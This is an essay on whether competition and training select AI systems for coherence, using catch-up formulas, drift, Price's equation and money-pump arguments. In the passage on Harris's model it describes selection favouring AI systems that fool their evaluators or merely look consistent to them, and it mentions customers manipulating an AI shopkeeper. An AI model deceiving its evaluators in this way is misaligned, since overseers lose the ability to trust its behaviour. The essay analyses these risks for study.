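# How strong and how fast selection for coherence in AI systems is

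## The hot mess hypothesis and the reply from selection

Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of goals and do not undo each other. A well-known argument about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assumes that such systems will be coherent. In that argument, developers build a machine far more capable than any person, its goal differs slightly from the one they meant to give it, and it pursues the wrong goal so consistently that it overrides anyone who stands in the way. A machine whose actions kept cancelling each other out would be dangerous in a different way, more like a badly run chemical plant. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems become more or less coherent as they become more capable.

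In his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. People are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they sabotage themselves and change their minds about what they want. Language models that misbehave are rarely pursuing a rival goal, and a small change in the wording of a request, or in the random numbers used to generate the output, is often enough to change what they do. He also argued more generally that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strong constraint on a system, and should get harder to satisfy as the system gets more complex.

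Those who expect more coherence often appeal to competition. They argue that incoherent systems do worse, so customers drop them and training corrects them, until the systems that remain are coherent. It is hard to know how much selection this would take.

### The survey

There was no accepted measure of coherence, so Sohl-Dickstein collected opinions. He recruited 14 people he knew, who all had a PhD or were working towards one and had research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists totalling 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five volunteers, one of whom had also written the list of organisms, ranked all 60 entities by intelligence. Six different volunteers ranked them by coherence. He phrased the coherence question in several ways, asking how well a single fixed utility function (a score for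 how good each outcome is) would explain the entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He did not tell the volunteers his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order of the list for each of them.

He then averaged the ranks. Within each category (living creatures, institutions and machine learning models), the entities that one group ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence with the other group. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, a sceptical summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the correlation as strong for creatures and models and moderate for institutions.

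Volunteers largely agreed about intelligence, even across categories as different as ants and governments, but their rankings of coherence differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein points out that the error bars are still smaller than the effect, but a stable average is hard to interpret if six people understood the question in different ways. He also suggests that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone and only look less so, because people understand fewer of the things a crow does. The choice of institutions to rank may also have produced some of the pattern. Institutions that come readily to mind have usually succeeded through either cleverness or singleness of purpose, so among them the two traits will look opposed even if they are unrelated in general. He called the exercise a pilot, which seems right, since it is decent evidence of what eleven well-informed raters believe but weak evidence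 about coherence itself.

The volunteers rated machine learning models as far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might be the reason, since greater intelligence persists in a species only if individuals use it to survive and reproduce. His opponents can appeal to the same mechanism, because if selection made animals more coherent than they would otherwise have been, it might do the same for machines.

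He qualified the suggestion in a footnote, saying that evolution does not necessarily favour coherence and can spread traits that leave a whole species worse off. His examples are the peacock's tail and the fiddler crab's outsized claw, which spread because males that have them out-reproduce males that lack them. By the same logic, coherence spreads only where it helps a variant outcompete its rivals.

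### The reply

In an early reply to the essay, a critic accepted the survey for the sake of argument but focused on "general competence", defined as the product of intelligence and coherence. The critic argued that the classic arguments about AI risk still hold if competence replaces intelligence, and that competence is roughly what developers train for when they train systems to do things for them. Incoherent systems would struggle to take over the world, but they would also struggle against more coherent rivals in the marketplace, and possibly even in training. This argument did not require today's systems to be coherent, and the critic expected AI systems to be about as much of a mess as humans, at least at first.

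Sohl-Dickstein had written down nearly the same product. In his version, the capability an entity brings to a goal is its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. But he concluded that effectiveness can rise while coherence falls, provided total capability grows fast enough.

The reply from selection holds for rivals of similar capability, but it can fail for rivals a generation apart. Suppose one model has a raw capability of 100 and applies 60% of it coherently, for an effective capability of 60. A newer model has a raw capability of 200 and applies 40% of it coherently, for an effective capability of 80. Buyers who care about results will choose the newer model, and competition will have replaced a more coherent system with a less coherent one. If both models had a raw capability of 100, the more coherent one would win, 60 to 40. Across generations, the reply holds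 only if the loss of coherence outweighs the gain in capability, and doubling raw capability is enough to offset halving coherence.

The reply therefore depends on quantities, although people usually present it as a matter of principle. It requires figures for how much incoherence disadvantages a system in each round of competition and how many rounds there are, and some idea of how long conditions stay stable before new capabilities change the competition.

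### What incoherence looks like

The standard illustration of a cost is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent with inconsistent preferences, that leaves it poorer with nothing gained. Take a software agent that buys cloud storage for a company and can choose among these plans:

| Plan | Speed | Price | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | worst | best | middle |
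| C | middle | worst | best |

The agent follows a sensible-looking rule. It switches plans whenever another plan beats its current one on two of three counts (price, speed and support) and the switching fee is no more than $1. It starts on plan A with $100. Plan B beats A on price and support, so the agent pays $1 and switches. Plan C beats B on speed and support, so it pays another $1. Plan A beats C on speed and price, so it pays a third dollar and returns to plan A with $97. After 33 such circuits, it is on plan A with $1 left.

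If a broker arranges the offers and keeps the fees, this is exploitation, which means that another party gains from a system's inconsistent choices at the expense of the system or its owner. The loss depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. An agent that gets one offer a year loses a dollar a year, while one that gets fifty offers a day from a broker empties the account in two days. Researchers dispute whether many such brokers exist.

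"Coherence" is now also used in a narrower sense. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) set out to test the hypothesis on language models and measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. An agent can have no error-incoherence and still be incoherent in the general sense. If the storage agent is run a hundred times, it goes round the same circle each time, so its error-incoherence is zero even though its preferences are inconsistent. In the discussion under a critique of that work, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a member of the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise.

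Another participant in the same discussion distinguished relative from absolute coherence, which may resolve part of the original disagreement. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together towards some end. Google was probably more coherent in the relative sense when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more today. The survey question seems closer to relative coherence, whereas customers pay mostly for absolute coherence. A system could get better at long projects while wasting a growing share of its resources.

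### Where selection acts on AI systems

Selection keeps or copies some variants more than others because of how they perform. It requires that the variants differ in the trait (variation), that something keeps or copies the better performers more often (retention), and that the trait carries over to whatever comes next (transmission). If customers abandoned every erratic assistant but developers then built the next assistants by an unrelated method, the customers' choices would have no effect on how erratic the new ones were. One cycle of variation, comparison and retention is a round. AI systems go through rounds at three levels, which differ greatly in speed and in what they reward.

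The fastest level is the training update. A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers first train it to predict text: a program compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word and shifts the weights slightly, so that the actual word becomes likelier. Post-training is everything that comes after this. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automated check rates the attempts, and each update makes the better-rated kind of attempt more likely. Here the variants are the attempts and a round is one update. Transmission is close to complete, because the same weights carry on into the next round. (Text prediction fits the scheme less well, since it corrects one model towards a known answer and compares no rivals.)

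Whether these updates favour coherence depends on the ratings. An agent that writes a file, deletes it and writes it again gets full marks if the rating depends only on the final file. Sohl-Dickstein gives two more reasons why training need not produce coherence. First, people use trained models in settings unlike the training tasks, where it is unclear that the models are optimising anything. Second, reinforcement learning usually has no fixed objective, because the model learns from out-of-date records of its own behaviour and often from a second network whose outputs change during training. Hägele and colleagues add that a language model is not an optimiser before reinforcement learning, so developers have to train it to act as one.

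Selection also happens at a level above the update, when the developer chooses among candidate models. A company may train several versions with different data or settings, test them, release one and drop the rest. Each release decision is one round. The winner's traits can reach its successor if the developer continues from the same weights, reuses the data or training methods, or trains the new model on the older one's outputs, which is called distillation. Transmission is how far a trait carries over by any of these routes, and a lineage is a series of models each built from the previous one or with its methods. Developers also choose with an aim in mind, as breeders do. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* bases its version of the reply on this point, noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are putting considerable effort into systems that solve very hard problems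 reliably over long periods. Such deliberate effort can work much faster than blind competition, provided developers can measure the trait they want.

The last form of selection is users' choice among released models, where a round is one buyer's decision to adopt, renew or switch. This is the marketplace the original reply referred to. Transmission is least direct here, because a purchase copies nothing and only sends money and usage data to a developer, who may or may not work out why customers stayed and build the next model accordingly. Buyers also see finished work, price and speed, and notice incoherence only when it makes one of these worse.

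### Cost, rounds and time

Incoherence matters for selection only insofar as it changes which variants survive. Selection strength is the proportional advantage per round, in copies, use or reinforcement, that a more coherent variant has over a less coherent one. If 1,050 customers renew with the more coherent of two otherwise equal assistants for every 1,000 who renew with the other, the selection strength is 5% per renewal. Selection against a fault that looks serious in a laboratory can be near zero if buyers never run into it. A minor fault can be strongly selected against if it breaks every tenth invoice.

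A lineage's effective generations are the rounds in which variants differed in coherence, were kept or dropped partly for that reason, and passed the trait on. Suppose a developer has released ten models, but the candidates differed noticeably in coherence on only four of those occasions, coherence influenced the choice on three of the four, and the trait carried over to the next model on two of the three. The lineage then has two effective generations. Chance makes such a small number of rounds even less dependable. For example, a rival's outage in launch week can decide which of two models survives. Biologists use the term "drift" for change that is due to luck rather than performance.

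Time also limits selection for coherence, because an advantage accumulates only while successive rounds of selection reward the same thing, and capability growth keeps changing the tasks. A developer may train an agent not to contradict itself over an hour's work, then give its successor week-long projects that involve different tools and dozens of other agents. Only some of the old habits will be useful in the new work. The successor will also have new ways to undo what it has done.

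## Theory: how many rounds a given advantage needs

A more coherent variant that gains slightly on its rivals in every round will eventually replace them if nothing else changes. How many rounds this takes depends on how rare the variant is at the start and how large its advantage is. Biologists and economists worked out the arithmetic for other traits, and most of it carries over to coherence, although some of its assumptions fit AI systems badly.

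### The catch-up time

Suppose that copies of a coherent model and an incoherent model compete for the same work. In each round the number of coherent copies grows by a factor g, and the number of incoherent copies grows by a smaller factor h. After k rounds, the ratio of coherent to incoherent copies is the starting ratio multiplied by g/h, k times over. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

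log(ratio after k rounds) = log(starting ratio) + k × (log g − log h)

So the log of the ratio rises by the same amount every round, and that amount is the difference between the two log growth rates. The variants are level when the ratio is 1 and its log is 0, which gives the time to catch up:

rounds needed = log(1 / starting ratio) ÷ (log g − log h)

With 1 coherent copy to 99 incoherent ones, the numerator of this fraction is the natural log of 99, about 4.6. For small advantages, the denominator nearly equals the selection strength, so it is about 0.01 for a 1% advantage.

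| Advantage per round | Rounds to draw level from 1 in 100 | Rounds to draw level from 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 92 |
| 1% | 460 | 921 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 9,210 |

(The first row treats a 10% advantage as a difference of exactly 0.10 in log growth rates. A growth factor exactly 1.1 times the rival's gives 0.095, and 48 rounds instead of 46.)

The size of the advantage matters far more than the starting share. Starting a hundred times rarer only doubles the number of rounds the coherent variant needs to reach half of all copies, while an advantage ten times weaker multiplies it by ten. At a 10% advantage, going from half to 99% takes another 46 rounds, as many as it took to reach half. After the first 23 rounds, the variant still has only about 9% of the copies, so an observer could easily conclude that selection for coherence was weak or absent.

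Growth rates in real competition vary from round to round. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, proved a version of the result for that case. They replace each log growth rate with its long-run average and show that the expected wait is at least the log of the initial disadvantage divided by the difference between these averages. The log ratio typically deviates from its trend by an amount proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, while the trend grows in proportion to the number of rounds itself. The trend is eventually much larger than the deviations, but in a short record the competitor with the lower long-run average can appear to have the higher one.

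Growth compounds, so the formula uses average log growth rather than average growth. A variant that grows by 50% in half its rounds and shrinks by 40% in the other half has an average growth factor of 1.05, yet one good round and one bad round leave it at 90% of its original size. Compounding penalizes this variation only when all of a variant's copies have their bad rounds at the same time, for instance because they share a flaw in their weights. If copies fail independently, a large lineage averages over the failures and grows by 5% a round. Error-incoherence is variation between separate attempts, which is closer to independent failure, so compounding alone does little to remove it.

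Selection can even favour copies that behave differently from each other. In Lo and Zhao's model, each copy of an AI system either performs a service for humans, which slows its own replication, or spends everything on replicating. Occasionally a shock hits every copy in a lineage at once, and humans prefer to restore the copies that helped them. Suppose that shocks come in 5% of rounds, helping uses up 10% of a copy's resources, humans always identify the helpers correctly, and no lineage can recover unaided. The lineage that grows fastest is then one whose copies each help with a probability of one half. Each copy seems to act at random, but the mix is a sensible hedge for the lineage as a whole. A lineage of uniform copies grows more slowly because either all its copies give up 10% of their resources in every normal round, or none of them help and the lineage dies out at the first shock.

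Lo and Zhao also simulated how long such a population takes to settle. They started with 101 types, ranging from copies that never help to copies that always do, and ran 40 rounds of strong human control, which cut the replication of unhelpful behaviour by 30% and added a reward for helping. Over the 50 rounds after they removed the control, the average share of helpful behaviour stayed at 0.87 or higher in all three settings, even though selection was moving it towards 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. The median time to come within 0.05 of those values ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, so at two cycles a year this is roughly 300 to 1,100 years.

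These simulations model selection for alignment, meaning behaviour that benefits humans, rather than for coherence. Lo and Zhao also describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the inputs. So the figure of 600 to 2,200 isn't an estimate for coherence. But the simulations show that the strength of selection matters a lot. After 40 rounds of strong selection established the trait, weak selection needed hundreds of rounds to wear it down.

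### Weaker pressure near the optimum

The table above assumes a constant advantage, but in practice the advantage shrinks as a population improves. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculated how much it shrinks in a very simple setting. Each round, the environment is in one of two states, the same for everyone, and each member of a lineage chooses one of two actions. Only members whose action matches the state have offspring. If the first state occurs 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest when its members choose the matching action 60% of the time, because a lineage that always chose it would die out the first time the second state occurred.

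A lineage that uses some other probability grows more slowly. If p is the best probability and f the actual one, then for small errors the growth lost per round is approximately

(f − p)² ÷ 2p(1 − p)

The loss depends on the square of the deviation, so halving the deviation cuts the pressure to a quarter. With the best probability at 0.60, their exact formula gives these values:

| Actual probability | Deviation | Log growth lost per round | Rounds for an optimal rival to draw level from 1 in 100 |
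|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.081 | 57 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 228 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 902 |

The square comes from the shape of the growth curve and has little to do with this particular game. Any smooth curve is nearly flat at its peak, so small departures from the peak reduce growth very little. Selection would therefore remove gross incoherence fairly quickly but take a very long time to remove the rest.

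That conclusion assumes that the best level of coherence is short of perfect, since the curve is flat at the top only in that case. This is plausible if coherence has drawbacks, such as the computing time an assistant spends checking each answer against its earlier ones. If perfect coherence were best and every remaining contradiction did the same amount of harm, halving the number of contradictions would only halve the selection pressure, so selection would still slow down, but much less.

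### Luck in small populations

The catch-up formula assumes that each variant has a very large number of copies. Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI does the same, so luck enters it only through shocks that affect a whole lineage. Drift, or luck, matters when few units compete. Millions of copies of one model may run at once, but its developer releases and retires them together. The competing units at the level of releases are therefore lineages, and there are few enough of them for drift to matter.

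Imagine N lineages of equal size, one of which has an advantage s. In each round, every place in the next set goes to a successor of some current lineage, at random but with better odds for the better one. An approximation due to Motoo Kimura, standard in population genetics, gives the probability that the better lineage eventually takes every place:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2Ns))

If ten lineages compete and none has an advantage, each has a 10% chance of eventually replacing the others. An advantage of 1% in every round raises a lineage's chance to about 11%. An advantage of 10% raises it to about 21%, so the lineage still loses about four times out of five. The exact figures depend on how lineages replace each other. Another standard model, the Moran model, replaces lineages one at a time instead of all together, and the same advantages then give about 10.5% and 15%.

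As a rough rule, selection outweighs luck when 2Ns is well above 1, where N is the number of lineages and s is the advantage. The advantage must therefore be well above 5% with ten lineages, but only well above 0.05% with a thousand. Even among many lineages, a new variant with an advantage can easily die out. With a thousand lineages and a 1% advantage, a single better lineage has about a 2% chance of taking over, which is twenty times its chance under pure luck.

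Drift is also fast when there are few competitors. Among ten equal lineages, luck alone leaves one lineage holding every place after roughly 20 rounds. A lineage with a 1% advantage that starts as one of ten needs about 220 rounds to become as common as the other nine combined, so chance will usually have eliminated all but one lineage long before the advantage has much effect. Chance matters less in selection within training, where an update can compare many attempts. A developer who tests candidates carefully can also reduce some of the luck in a release decision, but not in what happens to the model in the market.

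### When successors differ from their parents

Everything so far assumes that a variant hands on its coherence unchanged. An equation by the American population geneticist George Price drops that assumption and separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect transmission. Let z be a variant's coherence score, z′ the average score of its successors, and w its growth factor divided by the average growth factor of the population. Then

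change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E[w(z′ − z)]

where Cov is the covariance across the current population and E is the average over it. In words, the average coherence of the population changes for two reasons. More coherent variants may leave more successors than others, which is the first term. Successors may also be more or less coherent than the models they came from, which is the second term, and variants with more successors count for more in it.

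The selection and transmission terms can conflict. Suppose half of all deployed models score 0.8 for coherence, half score 0.6, and the first group grows 5% faster. Selection alone raises the average from 0.700 to about 0.702 in one round. Now suppose each new generation is more capable, handles longer tasks, and scores 0.010 lower than its predecessor because it has more ways to contradict itself. The average then falls to about 0.692. The more coherent models gain share in every such round, yet the population becomes less coherent. Average coherence would rise only if the loss in transmission were below about 0.0024 per round, roughly a quarter of the loss assumed here. The hot mess hypothesis is largely a claim about the transmission term, while the reply from selection concerns the selection term.

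Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, used the same equation in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) to ask whether evolution must make AI systems fitter, where fitness means the rate at which a system leaves descendants. If z is fitness itself and transmission is perfect, the equation gives the statistician Ronald Fisher's classic result that average fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, so it can never fall. Harris points out that this guarantee disappears when transmission is imperfect.

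In biology the second term is usually negative because most mutations are harmful, so the fittest design can lose to a less fit but more robust one. Harris describes designs as points on a landscape, with fitness as the height. Offspring of a design on a narrow peak slip down the sides, while most offspring on a broad peak stay near the top. In his formula with two dimensions of design, a peak as wide as a typical mutation has long-run growth equal to 38% of its height, while a peak three times as wide has 72%. The broader peak therefore wins even if the narrow one is 50% higher. Experiments with viruses have confirmed that a broad peak can beat a higher, narrower one. A model whose coherence depended on delicate training settings would be like a design on a narrow peak, since the next training run might well fail to reproduce that coherence.

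AI systems that design their own successors depart further from biology, because each step can be large and deliberate. Harris models the process as an endless tree of programs. Each program determines the probabilities of the designs that follow it, and humans determine fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Fitness need not rise in this model. In the simplest counterexample, each program has exactly one successor, which is less fit than the program that designed it. There are no alternatives to select among, so fitness can fall to zero.

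Harris then looks for conditions that rule this out. One is that every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Long-run growth is then at least η times the best fitness in the tree, but average fitness can still rise and fall forever. A stronger condition is that every program has at least a probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest reachable value. A developer could approximate locking by always keeping an unmodified version of each model in service.

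These theorems describe what happens after unlimited time, so they don't give a number of rounds. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and the merging of code from different lineages, both of which real developers rely on. Coherence rises with fitness only if it contributes to fitness. Harris similarly notes that if a system gains resources both from being useful and from fooling its evaluators, and the two gains add up and are inherited independently, selection under the locking condition pushes both usefulness and deception to their maximum. By the same reasoning, a system would gain from looking consistent to its evaluators even if it wasn't.

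### Learning instead of waiting

The waits in the catch-up table are long because it assumes that variants never change and that the population improves only when better variants replace worse ones. Lo and Zhao call this Darwinian adaptation and compare it with two faster kinds. In Lamarckian adaptation, individuals also learn during their lives and pass on what they learn, as when training changes a model's weights and later versions start from those weights. In agent-directed adaptation, a system also generates several variants of itself, has an evaluator pick the best, and continues learning from that one.

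They tested all three on the two-action game. The probability of the first state jumps permanently from 40% to 60%, and only 1 individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new optimal way. A Lamarckian learner closes 10% of its remaining gap each round. Each variant of an agent-directed system first closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. The expected number of rounds over 200,000 simulated histories was:

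| Mechanism | Rounds until the growth loss is 10% of its initial size | Rounds until it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per round | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per round | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Most of the Darwinian delay is the wait for a rare type to become common. That wait is about 114 rounds under the catch-up formula for an optimal type that starts at 1 in 10,000 with an advantage of 0.081. Learners avoid it because the majority can improve without being replaced. They would reach the right behaviour even if none of them had it at the start. Extra variants bring diminishing returns, as the last two rows show.

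Speed matters more because capability growth keeps changing the environment. If tasks changed this much every 50 rounds, a Darwinian population would always be adapting to conditions that no longer held, while a Lamarckian one would spend more than half its time close to the optimum. But in this example, the long-run Lamarckian rate exceeds the Darwinian one only if learning closes more than about 8% of the gap per round.

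The comparison also somewhat favors the two faster mechanisms, because it assumes that every learning step and every variant moves towards the true optimum. Lo and Zhao drop this assumption in another version, where the evaluator has the wrong target. The agent-directed system then converges on the wrong target as quickly as it would have on the right one, and generating more variants speeds this up, while performance as measured by the evaluator improves throughout.

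Selection on real outcomes can still correct the error if some lineage has the right behaviour, but only at the slow Darwinian pace. If the evaluator's target is 0.55 and the optimum is 0.60, the system gets close to 0.55 within about six rounds. Its remaining disadvantage is then only 0.005 per round, so a correct lineage that started at 1 in 10,000 would need about 1,800 rounds to become equally common. A smaller evaluator error therefore lasts longer, though it does less damage each round.

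The speed of selection for coherence therefore depends heavily on what developers measure. If they can score coherence directly and train on the score, a few dozen rounds might be enough. If they score something close to it, such as whether the final answer is correct, training will quickly make final answers more correct, but any remaining incoherence will be left for slower competition to remove.

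### Natural selection or breeding

People can also shorten the process by choosing variants on purpose. A developer that trains ten candidates and releases only the most coherent one raises that variant's share from 10% to 100% in one round. Through competition, a variant with a 10% advantage would need about 22 rounds to go from 10% to 50%. How far these slower estimates apply therefore depends on whether AI systems change by natural selection or by something more like breeding. Researchers disagree about this, mainly in debating whether AI will turn out selfish or hard to control, but much of the debate is also relevant to coherence.

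In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which amount to variation, retention and transmission. He expected selfish systems to result. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets these conditions but regard them as a bare minimum. They write that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The typical Darwinian case involves many small, undirected variations and inheritance from one or two parents, but AI developers make large changes on purpose, with some idea of what those changes will do, and borrow from competitors. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders choose which traits spread.

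Borrowing also changes how many rounds coherence needs to spread. If one laboratory found a training method that made models more coherent and its rivals copied it, coherence could spread through the industry within a release or two without any lineage dying out. But the first lineage would then lose its advantage, so being more coherent would no longer help it compete. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection weakens when lineages mix in this way. For coherence, this probably means that methods developers recognise as useful spread faster, while selection for everything else is weaker.

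The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could also inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Steels calls its potential speed "deeply alarming". Inheriting acquired traits is the Lamarckian shortcut from the previous section, though it would speed up useful traits as readily as dangerous ones.

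They also object that control is less centralised than the comparison with domestication suggests. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and even if its developer selects for docility, later users may select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by many people is still selection by people. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced the traditional crops and breeds without a central plan, and varied tastes make convergence on one type less likely. He adds that a drive for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The catch-up table supports a figure of that size for an advantage of around 0.1%, or for a trait that needs many separate steps, but a single step with a 10% advantage takes only dozens of rounds.

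Boudry's argument seems to fit current practice better, at least for large developers, who decide which models to train further and which to release. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but argue that regulators cannot act on it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. A model can also be in both situations at once, if its developer breeds it while users adapt their own copies.

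However, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that human-controlled breeding of complex AI systems can go wrong because breeders can judge only outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. The same applies to milder faults. Suppose that a model contradicts itself badly in 1 task out of 10,000, and its developer tests each candidate on 1,000 tasks. About nine times out of ten, the test will find no cases, so the developer will have no reason to prefer a candidate without the fault. If the model is then used for a million tasks a day, the fault will appear about a hundred times a day.

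## Argument: whether incoherence costs anything when nobody exploits it

The formulas above assume that a coherent variant has an advantage. The usual reason to expect one is a family of results called coherence arguments, which start from expected utility theory. An agent that follows the theory scores outcomes with a utility function, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. An agent behaves as if it did this when its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like the storage agent's. Independence means that its preference between two options stays the same when both are combined with the same chance of a third. Continuity means that a small enough risk of a bad outcome is always worth taking for a better prize. According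 to coherence arguments, an agent that breaks these axioms can give up something it values and get nothing in return.

### A force of unknown strength

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) argued that such losses create pressure towards coherence, which can act in three ways. An agent that can change its own preferences has a reason to repair them. Designers have a reason to make agents more coherent, and any selection process that rewards success pushes in the same direction. Coherent agents may also beat incoherent ones in competition. Grace examined self-repair in most detail and expected the other two to be similar.

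Grace's example is an assistant that agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. Grace was answering an objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so perhaps the assistant just likes that sequence of purchases. She replied that if the agent's actual preferences conflict, it has a reason to change, even if an observer could invent a goal that explains everything it did. Where users do the selecting, a simpler answer is that the user loses $52 a year whether or not the assistant likes the purchases.

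Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and she suggests there may even have been some pressure the other way, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), she writes that before an agent will repair itself, it has to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic loss large enough to matter, treat that loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. She adds that, for all anyone knows, the pressure acts "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

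### Which violations lose anything

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems don't support the claim people make for them. Thornley points out that the best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows only that satisfying the axioms is equivalent to being representable as an expected utility maximiser, and has nothing to do with losses. Money-pump arguments do connect the axioms to losses, but only with further assumptions, one of which Thornley thinks is probably false.

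Someone with incomplete preferences may be torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still be torn if the egg comes with an extra dollar. This person is not indifferent between the egg and the album, because someone who was indifferent would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It seems to allow a money pump in which the person swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, and ends up a dollar poorer. But the person's preferences don't require either swap. An agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, and following this rule never requires it to act against its preferences.

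Thornley accepts that an agent with strictly cyclic preferences can be money-pumped, so the storage agent is still exploitable. His objection is narrower than its title suggests, but it matters because the most extensive treatment, Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), assumes completeness in its money pumps for the other axioms. Economists had reached a similar result much earlier. *On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) showed that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

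John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that gaps in preferences are harmful even when nobody runs a money pump. In *Why Not Subagents?*, two people share a pizza and either can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy and the other vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If the offers happen to come in that order, they are stuck with mushroom. Each would do better on average if they agreed to drop a veto with some suitable probability, so a system with gaps has a reason to fill them.

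Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, answered with a rule that makes the agent compare whole plans instead of single swaps. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule can avoid sure losses and take sure gains even if its preferences stay incomplete. This seems right for agents that plan ahead. But an assistant that starts every conversation afresh cannot remember what it turned down in earlier ones, so it may still lose because its preferences are incomplete.

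Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, notes that nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any risk of disaster, however small. That may be a poor use of money, but the agent gets the safety it paid for, so it has no guaranteed loss.

### Who would run the pump?

A commenter on Thornley's essay asked who would money-pump a superintelligence, since most money pumps seem contrived and unlikely to arise without an adversary. An inconsistent agent might lose money in financial markets, but it could learn to be consistent there and nowhere else.

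Bales develops the same point, arguing that purely hypothetical exploitation does no harm. An inconsistent agent loses something this way only if somebody knows about the inconsistency, wants to exploit it, and has the right goods to offer. Consistency also gives only limited protection, because most exploitation works in other ways. A fraudster gives the victim false information, and a better-informed investor profits from a worse-informed one, even if the victim's preferences are consistent.

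Competition among exploiters can protect the victim too. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, modelled consumers with inconsistent preferences over time and mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. A monopolist could exploit them, but in a competitive market no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she owns. Brokers competing for the storage agent's business would presumably undercut each other's switching fees, so the agent could keep cycling through its options while paying almost nothing. The result assumes frictionless trade, though. In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that transaction costs make such losses plausible, but only for agents that mispredict their own behaviour.

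A money pump can work without anyone intending harm. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, imagines a kindly ice cream seller who lets customers swap flavours for a token fee. A customer with circular preferences still loses money. A hostile party, however, can search for the rare situation in which an agent contradicts itself and then repeat it. AI systems may be especially vulnerable to this, because an exploit found on one copy usually works on all the others. Customers have already talked an AI shopkeeper into loss-making deals. The sums can be small, though. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) puts the average profit available from one model's inconsistent stock forecasts at about 0.2% of the amount staked.

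### Losses with no adversary

Other losses occur without anyone exploiting the incoherence. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of coherence arguments, borrows an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will spend a lot on taxis, even though the drivers charge their normal fares and don't know that anything is wrong.

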